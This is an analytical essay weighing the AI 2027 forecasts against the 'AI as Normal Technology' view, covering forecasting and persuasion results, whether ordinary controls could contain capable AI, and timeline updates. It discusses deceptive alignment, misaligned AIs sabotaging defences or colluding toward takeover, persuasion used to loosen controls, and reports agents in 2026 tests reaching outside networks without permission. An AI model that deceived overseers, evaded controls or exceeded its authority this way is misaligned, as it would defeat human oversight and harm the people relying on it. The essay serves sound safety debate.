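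Kokotajlo says the best researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones, but some of that difference may come from luck, funding and good colleagues, which an AI wouldn't gain by being smarter. Conversely, a small gap between top performers doesn't show that they are near the limit of what is possible. Elite sprinters finish close together because of the limits of human legs, and a car easily outruns all of them. The argument gives a decent reason to think that AI could do better research than any living scientist, but it doesn't indicate how much better.

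Narayanan noticed that Kokotajlo's two positions are in tension. If AI is only slightly better than the best humans at most tasks, it can't also be far out on a long tail of ability. Kokotajlo replied that the length of the tail depends on the field, and guessed that the world's best plumber might be only twice as fast as a typical one. That seems right, but it means the heavy-tail argument has to be made field by field, and it applies least to tasks where chance limits how far error can be reduced.

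Alexander grants that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that there may not be much room to improve at it, but he points out that its apparent limit has moved before. In 1980, professional pundits were the obvious candidates for the best forecasters. Philip Tetlock, who began studying the subject around 1985, then found a small group of "superforecasters" who did better, and around 2015 Metaculus improved on individuals by weighting and combining many people's forecasts. Alexander adds that human evolution on the African savanna did not select for accurate probability forecasts.

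### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025 that this last point misses their argument. They said they never thought that biology sets the limit of human ability, and they would not expect a prehistoric human to predict elections. They argue that people are capable because of their tools, which now include AI, so better AI will often also improve the performance of the people it is compared with.

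Garfinkel and colleagues had parodied this argument too. They write that humans can be any size because they can stand on chairs or on one another's shoulders, and that no machine could ever be larger than the same machine and a human together. The parody works because combining things adds their sizes but often doesn't add their abilities. For example, a person paired with a strong chess program will usually make the team worse by overruling it and contributes nothing by always following its moves.

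The claim that AI won't outperform people can hardly fail if the people may use the same AI, because they can match its answers by copying them. In that case, the claim doesn't show that people contribute anything. It is informative only if the people have weaker tools than the AI they are competing with, or if they improve on its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor's original prediction is testable because it specifies "simple automated tools".

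Speed is a further difficulty because, as with the superhuman coder, people could check only a small part of what a very fast AI produced. A human-AI team can therefore work at the AI's speed only by giving up most of the human judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we learn little about who would end up in control by comparing AI with unaided humans, but a comparison with humans who use AI has to include the time they take.

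### The forecasting prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple tools. They don't say how large a lead would be meaningful. They also say it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration, where events that a forecaster calls 80% likely don't happen about 80% of the time.

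In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) launched a benchmark comparing AI with human forecasters, and its professionals were still ahead. Metaculus projected that AI would pass the site's wider community by April and the professionals by mid-2027. These figures were for ordinary models. Specialised systems put a model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process, which Metaculus estimated was equivalent to about nine months of progress. Alexander used that estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* to put the best systems of July 2026 at about 31 on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for the top professionals.

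People and AIs also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about 50 questions, such as who will win Nepal's elections or whether the United States will attack Iran. In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and an AI from the start-up Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won it in September, and that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places.

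Luck can strongly affect scores over only 50 questions. If the true chance on each of 50 separate questions is 70%, a forecaster who says 60% will get a better total score than one who says 70% more than one time in five. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, calls Cup results more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. It also cites steadier evidence from July, when the Forecasting Research Institute found AI statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, ForecastBench.

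Start-ups also point to their profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Such profits are less impressive as evidence of accuracy, because an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week and take the easy money before anyone else does. People whose AIs lost money are also less likely to tell journalists.

The Cup differs from the contest that Narayanan and Kapoor described because its questions go beyond geopolitics and AI competes against individual entrants rather than an organised team of professionals. It is also harder on AI than their wording requires, since top human forecasters already use AI for research. But their prediction still stands mainly because AI has only matched human forecasters. If people are already close to the irreducible error, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving much. If its scores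 keep rising past the professionals' at the same rate, the prediction will be wrong.

The way the AIs caught up fits the theory less well. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian election board documents and tracked the Pope's travel plans through Vatican newsletters. Telling the Future says an AI can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. A large enough team of people could do the same reading, but few teams would do it for every question. How much work a forecaster can do seems to matter more than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed, which makes forecasting a little more like chess.

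AI is worse at conditional forecasting questions, such as how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, than at ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found a significant gap about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared. The experts Scott Alexander consulted for that post thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are more useful for choosing policies, so a superintelligence would have to be good at them too.

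### The persuasion prediction

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The best evidence so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations.

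In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

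| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by one point, which could easily have been chance, and the AI still beat them.

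The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuasion correlated closely with the number of claims and less closely with the number of accurate claims.

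The experiment gives both sides some support. Message for message, the AI was no more persuasive than a good debater, which fits Narayanan's view that text can only be so persuasive. But speed and volume seem to explain most of the gap, and Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that human speed limits are irrelevant in most areas. However, the experiment didn't allow the human persuaders any tools, and it disabled copying and pasting, so they couldn't use prepared answers or an AI's.

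The fourth experiment was the first to test whether people would give something up. It gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, they chatted with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or with an AI on an unrelated topic. Compared with the unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p and Claude by 21.3p. The canvassers had to type, which is probably not how they usually work.

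The effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in their April 2025 essay why a test like this wouldn't settle their prediction. They discussed an earlier study in which AI tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity, and wrote that because people often donate willingly, such tests don't necessarily show whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. A £1 donation is an even weaker test. The result is strong evidence against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, at least in text, but it leaves the prediction about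 self-interest mostly untested. A more direct test would ask people to give up something they wanted to keep, such as a password or a good contract, and would be hard to run ethically.

The self-interest condition may also exclude the kind of persuasion that matters most in *AI 2027*. Senior officials in the scenario rely on Agent-5 because its advice seems to serve them, so it only has to mislead them about where their interests lie, not talk them into anything they know to be harmful. Hackenburg and colleagues found that people were poor at noticing when they were being misled. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the partner had lied or made things up.

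## Could ordinary controls contain very capable AI?

Persuasion matters in AI 2027 because people give the AIs most of their power. In the race ending, each decision, from keeping Agent-4 running to relying on its successor, looks sensible to the people making it, because refusing would mean giving up a useful system while a rival kept its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep capable AI systems from acquiring enormous power. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that people who fear superintelligence have largely given up on preventing this and rely instead on alignment, so that an AI with such power will use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer control, which means limiting and overseeing what an AI can do, whatever its goals.

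### Trust earned in minor roles

Narayanan and Kapoor's first argument is that they expect organisations to make AI systems prove themselves in many small jobs before trusting them with consequential decisions, so an AI without common sense should never gain real power. Suppose a robot is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it takes the order so literally that it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and its makers would redesign it.

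They also want controls that fall between two extremes. One extreme is to trust the AI's own judgement about safety. The other is to have a person approve every action, which they expect to fail because the person would start approving everything automatically or a less careful competitor would win. Between these, they suggest methods that engineers and security specialists already use:

- Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards.
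- Monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly.
- "Least privilege" gives each system only the access that its task requires.
- Circuit breakers stop the system when it crosses a preset safety limit.
- Designers make important actions reversible.
- Simpler, more reliable AIs oversee more capable ones.

A company that uses an AI to pay its invoices could give it access to one account, cap its daily spending and hold each payment for a day so that staff can cancel it. If the AI malfunctions or has goals of its own, the company can lose at most what the cap allows, even if nobody knows what those goals are.

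A spending cap works only if the AI can't get around it or talk someone into raising it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that control is much more tractable if AI is not meaningfully more capable than people who use AI themselves, especially if superhuman persuasion is an unfounded worry. Their case for control therefore depends on their doubts about superintelligence. The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues make that worry look better founded than it did in April 2025, although a typed conversation about a £1 donation is very different from persuading a finance department to raise its spending limits.

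### An AI that behaves well while it is weak

Small jobs are a good way to detect an AI that is incompetent or too literal, but a much worse way to detect one that knows it is being tested and behaves well until it has more power. A developer can learn a lot from 30,000 safe car journeys because the next journey will probably resemble them. But if an AI would act differently once it could get away with it, the developer can't learn that from any number of small jobs, because none of them gives the AI that chance.

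Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models already show some deception, but they consider deceptive alignment no more than an important engineering problem. Developers already test for deception, can examine a model's internal workings, and can use better AI to improve detection. If detection fails, other safeguards around the model remain.

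AI 2027 gives its human characters some of these advantages, since Agent-4's overseers catch it. The race ending goes badly because the committee continues anyway, so at that point the technical controls have worked better than the committee. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that people can avoid this choice. The forecasters would answer that competition makes the bad choice likely, and that a later system would leave less evidence.

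The two sides also disagree about how much to prepare for such an uncertain danger. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could help find out. Replying for the AI Futures Project, Alexander compares this to early March 2020, when some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID pandemic because it still required several unproven assumptions. He is right that uncertainty is no reason to assume safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor do favour defences against misalignment, mostly ones that would also help against human attackers such as hackers.

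### Password thieves and Mossad

Alexander agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level, because it gives people time to find something better. In the slowdown ending, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. He also accepts that ordinary controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but he doesn't think it will.

To explain why, he borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password and some caution about strange emails will probably protect you from everyone else, but no precaution will help if Mossad wants your data.

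Alexander thinks ordinary cybersecurity relies on some convenient assumptions. You can trust certain tools, such as your spam filter, not to work against you. Your attackers won't spend a government's budget on you, and they can't overturn the legal system that protects you. A hostile superintelligence could violate all of these assumptions. Intelligence agencies face opponents more like this, so they care about loyalty as well as computer security. The CIA has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies, however good its security is. Alexander sees alignment as the equivalent of making sure that your own agents are loyal.

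The comparison explains well why loyalty matters when the possible enemy also does your work. But it supports control too, because intelligence agencies can't be sure who is loyal and so also restrict what each employee can see and do. The analogy assumes part of what Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Mossad is dangerous because it has a state's money, staff and legal protection, as well as clever people. An AI in a laboratory starts without these resources and would have to steal them or persuade people to provide them. Alexander's argument therefore works only if the AI is so much more capable than its overseers that it could get them despite the overseers' precautions.

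The two camps recommend nearly the same precautions for present systems. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they agree that alignment is unsolved, that tests often miss misalignment, and that people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned. They also agree that current AIs should not autonomously control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. The forecasters would consider giving AIs important responsibilities later, if rigorous evidence showed that it was safe. They expect controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect those controls to keep helping.

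If governments followed this joint advice, Agent-5 could not rise in the way AI 2027 describes. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether governments would follow it under pressure from a rival.

### Competition and the military

Narayanan and Kapoor think societies know how to deal with companies that sacrifice safety to compete. American steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms did this while other people bore the cost of accidents, until regulation made the firms pay. The market can help too. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads in self-driving safety. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

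"AI as Normal Technology" admits that social media is an exception to the pattern in which customers and regulators respond to product failures. Investigators can usually tell whether a car crash was caused by a fault in the car, but researchers still argue about how much harm recommendation algorithms cause. This exception is a problem for the paper's argument about misaligned AI, because a system that behaved well until it was powerful would cause no early accidents for customers or regulators to react to.

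"AI as Normal Technology" finds no obvious reason why countries would compete by neglecting safety, because most accidents hurt the country that allowed them. It compares AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But this analysis leaves out military AI, which the paper acknowledges is a real concern.

Excluding military AI leaves out a main part of the forecasters' story. Most of the pressures that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are also weaker in the military. An army has no customers who can leave for a safer supplier, and secrecy can hide its failures from the public. Its leaders may think that waiting would lose them a war. An army can try out AI in supply depots and exercises, but it rarely gets to test a system in a war against an equal opponent, where it most needs to know how the system will perform.

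Militaries also have reasons to be cautious. Commanders don't want weapons that ignore orders, and armed forces have long experience of restricting access and requiring authorisation. These habits might be enough to contain AI. If they aren't, this route to an AI takeover would remain open even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about hospitals and banks.

### Would the defenders stay weak?

Vitalik Buterin objects to a later part of the scenario, after the misaligned AIs have become very powerful. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay in July and answered it in comments. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike abilities while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though the scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a world with such medicine should also be much better at protecting itself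 from an engineered disease, which is how the AI kills most people in the race ending.

Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, rapid testing and quarantine threefold, and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18. A carrier who would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. These are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the measures don't overlap. Clean air in offices adds less, for example, if infected people already stay at home. Buterin thinks a good chance of partial failure might deter an AI that was already in a comfortable position, though he doesn't claim that humanity would win cleanly.

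He is optimistic about cybersecurity for a similar reason. If developers can use superhuman AI to find flaws, they can fix them before releasing their software. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a precedent in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download these tools, but defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

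The normal-technology critics also warn that the transition to AI won't be smooth, because schools, hospitals and power grids have weak defences, and attackers can use AI without going through slow organisational adoption. This is an awkward consequence of their own view, since if institutions take decades to adopt AI, many will also be slow to adopt AI defences. They recommend public investment to speed up the adoption of these defences, but say the US government has so far done little.

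Kokotajlo accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, provided a trustworthy AI of similar ability was helping the defenders. His main reply is that no such AI exists in the race ending. He imagines that the leading company absorbs or crushes its American rivals, and that both its AI and China's are misaligned. These AIs would therefore design most of the defences, and could do good work on everything except the projects that would stop them. He adds that protection from hacking wouldn't save France if it then had to fight robot armies built by the two largest economies.

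To catch such sabotage, Tom Davidson suggested that the company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, because a missing project is easy to excuse. Outsiders can already list reforms that OpenAI isn't making, and few people treat the omissions as proof of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that a company united behind the check would have much more leverage over its AI than a few critics have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded this, but said he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and where only a few employees were worried.

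The size of the leader's advantage also matters. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same, whereas faster-than-exponential growth lets the leader pull away. An AI six months ahead of the second-best is twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, but 64 times as capable if the doubling time falls to one month. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month gap would probably be too much for the defenders. Davidson is less worried, because building factories and installing equipment could take either side years.

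Buterin's critique is a good rebuttal to the claim that superintelligence would automatically defeat humanity. It is weaker against the race ending, where one group of allied AIs controls both the attack and most of the defence. Buterin concludes that several groups should have powerful AI. Kokotajlo also dislikes the idea of one dominant AI, but he would prefer international regulation. He grants that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in the story. Extra AIs would help only if at least one sided with people. Finnveden worries that several misaligned AIs would cooperate against humanity and divide the gains, while Davidson thinks one of them might expose the others in return for a better offer.

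### Agents that exceeded their authority

According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that AI systems in internal tests had reached outside networks without permission, most seriously at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI's agents got access to Hugging Face even though nobody had given them authority over it, which counts against the idea that AI gains power only when people grant it. Isolation from outside networks, a fairly ordinary control, failed at a leading AI company against systems far weaker than Agent-5.

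The incident wasn't a full test of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, though. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its monitoring caught the agents, but only after they had got in. Unauthorised access to another company's systems is serious, but it is far from the power that Agent-5 acquires.

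Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to blaming the agents at all, because this draws attention away from how the company designed the tests and what its managers decided. Their objection is close to the normal-technology view and is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible. It doesn't rule out misalignment, since a company can be careless with a system that also fails to do what its developers intended.

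For the forecasters, the incidents are evidence that developers can't yet reliably keep capable agents within their instructions. They are weaker evidence for a plot like Agent-4's. The security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent had not really run amok. It pursued the goal of its test much further than the researchers intended, so it was more like the robot that steals paperclips than an AI that hides its aims for months to gain trust. But people mostly hear about cases that someone catches, so the lack of a known case of patient deception is only modestly reassuring.

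Buterin's argument gets mixed support. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun notes that the ability to find security flaws can help people protect systems as well as break into them. He sees less to fear if attackers and defenders have comparable AI. In the Hugging Face attack, the two sides probably didn't have comparable AI, because OpenAI says the main model behind the attack was one it had kept for internal use.

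## Whose predictions have held up since April 2025?

*AI 2027* attached numbers and dates to many events in 2025 and 2026, so people can check its record. The forecasters graded the first year themselves. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the things they could measure moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

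### Grading the first year

The graders compare how fast each measure moved in reality with how fast it moved in the story. A pace of 1 means the two speeds were equal, and a pace of 0.5 means that a change that took six months in the story would take a year in reality. The 65% figure is therefore a speed relative to the story, not the share of predictions that came true or the probability that the scenario is right.

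AI 2027 has the takeoff starting at the beginning of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to the end of 2027. The same calculation moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters add some more time because they expect companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly than before, so their adjusted takeoff runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

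The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. A simple average of all 15 gives a pace of 75%, and the median is 84%. The forecasters averaged within each category first, so that computing power counted only once, and got a less favorable 58% to 66%. Their argument, which seems right, is that computing power is less informative than other measures because they are mainly unsure what abilities a given amount of it will produce.

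| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Some of the grades depend on which forecast the graders compare with reality. Coding time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the website's curve, which titotal objected to. The forecasters report both numbers, but an outside grader might have judged them by the curve that readers saw.

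AI 2027's predictions did worst on how much AI speeds up software research, scoring 17%. In a reply to criticism at Second Thoughts, one of the graders says the score is so low mostly because the graders had revised their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. By the end of 2025, their estimate of the speed-up was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario.

The qualitative grades depend more on judgement. AI 2027 correctly predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants and that the agents would struggle to find users. It also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. The graders call Grok's "MechaHitler" episode a potential counterexample but don't decide whether it counts, because users prompted some of the behaviour and a footnote had excluded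 prompted cases. They also admit that some predictions were easy, including a long passage about how companies train models that was already true at publication.

The mistake about how far ahead the leading company would be matters more to the story than the one about SWE-bench. With a lead of two months or less, several companies would probably reach each milestone at about the same time. That would make it harder for one company's AI to control most of the defences, as happens in the race ending, but it would also give each company more reason to hurry.

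Even if every prediction AI 2027 made for 2025 had come true, that would be little evidence for its most disputed part, the intelligence explosion that begins in 2027. The scenario's first year mostly continues existing trends. Someone who expected AI to keep improving and then run into a shortage of good research ideas could have made nearly the same predictions for 2025.

The forecasters repeated the comparison in August 2026 and put the pace at about 70% to 90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

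### Dates that moved out and back

The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later, and the dates are hard to compare because they cover several milestones. Strong AGI can do virtually everything that top humans can. An automated coder is a much less demanding milestone, which a company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Under the forecasters' latest definition, a company has a superhuman AI researcher roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

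| Milestone | Forecaster | Median date, with the date of the forecast in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | Kokotajlo | 2028 (April 2025), 2030 (November 2025) |
| Strong AGI | Lifland | 2031 (April 2025), 2035 (November 2025) |
| Strong AGI | Larsen | 2031 (April 2025), 2033 (November 2025) |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (early 2026), mid-2028 (April 2026), November 2027 (August 2026) |
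| Automated coder | Lifland | Early 2030s (early 2026), January 2030 (August 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 (August 2026), 2027 (November 2026) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland | About 2030 (before November 2026), 2027 (November 2026) |

During 2025 the forecasters moved every date later, partly because of events and partly because they improved their model. They first moved dates earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that METR had revised its tests and that new models had kept up the fast trend of 2024 onward. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.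 That last change is a judgement about what the milestone requires, which trend data can't determine.

In August they added a method based on coding uplift instead of time horizons. Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work when they use AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The tracked quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and would put the automated coder's arrival in May 2028.

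This is easier to argue about than a ten-year time horizon, but the starting value is uncertain. Kokotajlo's lower bound is 1.04, from METR's trial with open-source developers, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026. If the starting value is 1.04 and his other numbers stay the same, the automated coder arrives in 2030 instead of 2028. The doubling time also comes largely from employees' self-reports. Lifland and colleagues correctly point out that exaggeration wouldn't affect the doubling time much unless it was getting worse, but employees who use AI more every month might well become more enthusiastic too.

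The forecasters found it somewhat encouraging that coding uplift, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates, but their ranges were still very wide. Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

### Five months ahead?

Less than three months later, they changed their minds again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

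Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters take this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling, counted multiplicatively, is 2^0.8). They say this puts Anthropic five months ahead of AI 2027.

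In AI 2027, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software accounts for half of all progress, as the forecasters assumed in their takeoff forecast, overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI would therefore be ahead of the scenario. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI caused the same share of the acceleration at the low end, it would speed up progress only about 1.2-fold, roughly what the scenario assumed for early 2026. METR's range therefore runs from well behind AI 2027 to far ahead of it.

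It is also unclear how the claim fits with the August estimate of 70% to 90%. The August figure comes from comparing reality with many of the scenario's predictions, while the November figure is about AI's effect on research at a single company. That effect was the forecasters' worst measure when they graded 2025. Such a quick change from worst to best could mean that something important happened during 2026, or that nobody can measure this effect very well yet.

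Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), whose author works at OpenAI, reports other doubts. Some sceptics complained about a lack of empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions. Others noted that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities, so AI's own contribution would explain less of the improvement. METR's central finding is also about well-specified tasks, the kind on which Narayanan and Kapoor have always expected AI to do well.

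Even with Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the group's, the forecasters' own model gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up by November. When the forecasters keep only the runs that match that speed-up, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February date comes from runs that were unlikely under the model, and the forecasters say they couldn't reach strong conclusions about why the model had gone wrong. Until they do, I would put more weight on the simpler extrapolations, although those also depend heavily on data from Anthropic.

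Mowshowitz disagrees with the new forecast, though his views are much closer to the forecasters' than to Narayanan and Kapoor's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He also thinks people who changed their dates because of METR should have done so months earlier, since AI companies were already describing their internal progress.

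The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the forecasters are moving in the wrong direction. He uses figures released by OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. According to Naam, the length of the real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would imply from June to October. He adds that Anthropic hasn't released data of similar detail and quality.

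Naam and METR could both be right. They looked mainly at different companies. Research can also speed up a lot while AI still fails at long, messy tasks, as long as people break the work into pieces it can handle. But the forecasters' dates for an automated coder rest partly on METR's time horizons. If horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than those, AI may be very useful to researchers for years before it can replace them.

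### The missing rival scenario

Nobody can calculate a similar pace for Narayanan and Kapoor, because few of their predictions have dates and most of the dated ones run to 2030 or later. In the joint essay, they say that the end of a gradual path to strong AGI is further ahead than anyone can reasonably foresee or plan for.

The forecasters want their critics to offer more definite alternatives. The AI Futures Project invited readers to counter AI 2027 and planned to award thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Lifland told AXRP that a concrete story gives people a place to start, because they can point to an event and say whether they think it would happen. Kokotajlo asked Narayanan and Kapoor to write their own scenario, and they answered that such scenarios make sense only within his worldview.

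AI 2027 can follow one company because it assumes that what happens there determines nearly everything else. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the outcome depends on thousands of hospitals, law firms, regulators and schools making separate decisions over decades. A month-by-month story about that would have no obvious main character, and its details would be mostly arbitrary. Even the LessWrong story about a takeoff in 2032, which covers deployment in more detail, is about companies racing towards a takeoff.

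For the same reason, the forecasters' changing dates don't bring the two sides into agreement. When Lifland's median for strong AGI moved to 2035, he still expected automated research to cause a rapid acceleration, just later. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in AI as Normal Technology has a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground.

Still, Narayanan and Kapoor could be specific without writing a scenario. For example, they could give a range for the share of working hours that people will spend using AI in 2030, or for productivity growth. Others could then check whether AI was spreading faster than the two had expected. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their framework into a book for publication in 2027, which would be a natural place for such numbers.

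### Would a better model count against them?

Many people found GPT-5 disappointing when OpenAI released it in August 2025, and some took this as support for the normal-technology view. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that people who drew this conclusion might have misunderstood the thesis. The two don't think a disappointing model should move anyone towards their view, or that a breakthrough should move anyone away from it.

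The normal-technology critics' reluctance to read much into a single model release mostly follows from what they claim, though it can sound like a way to avoid being wrong. If the speed of AI's effects depends on how quickly people and organisations change, we can learn very little about it from one release, whether the model is good or bad. The critics also turned down support that they could easily have accepted, which people protecting a theory don't usually do.

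The normal-technology critics also doubt that a laboratory can build strong AGI on its own, and that AI will greatly outperform people with good tools at forecasting or persuasion. A new model could count against either claim. If a company trained a system entirely in its laboratory, and the system then learned several unfamiliar jobs as quickly as a good new employee, that would be evidence against the first claim even if few firms had bought the system yet.

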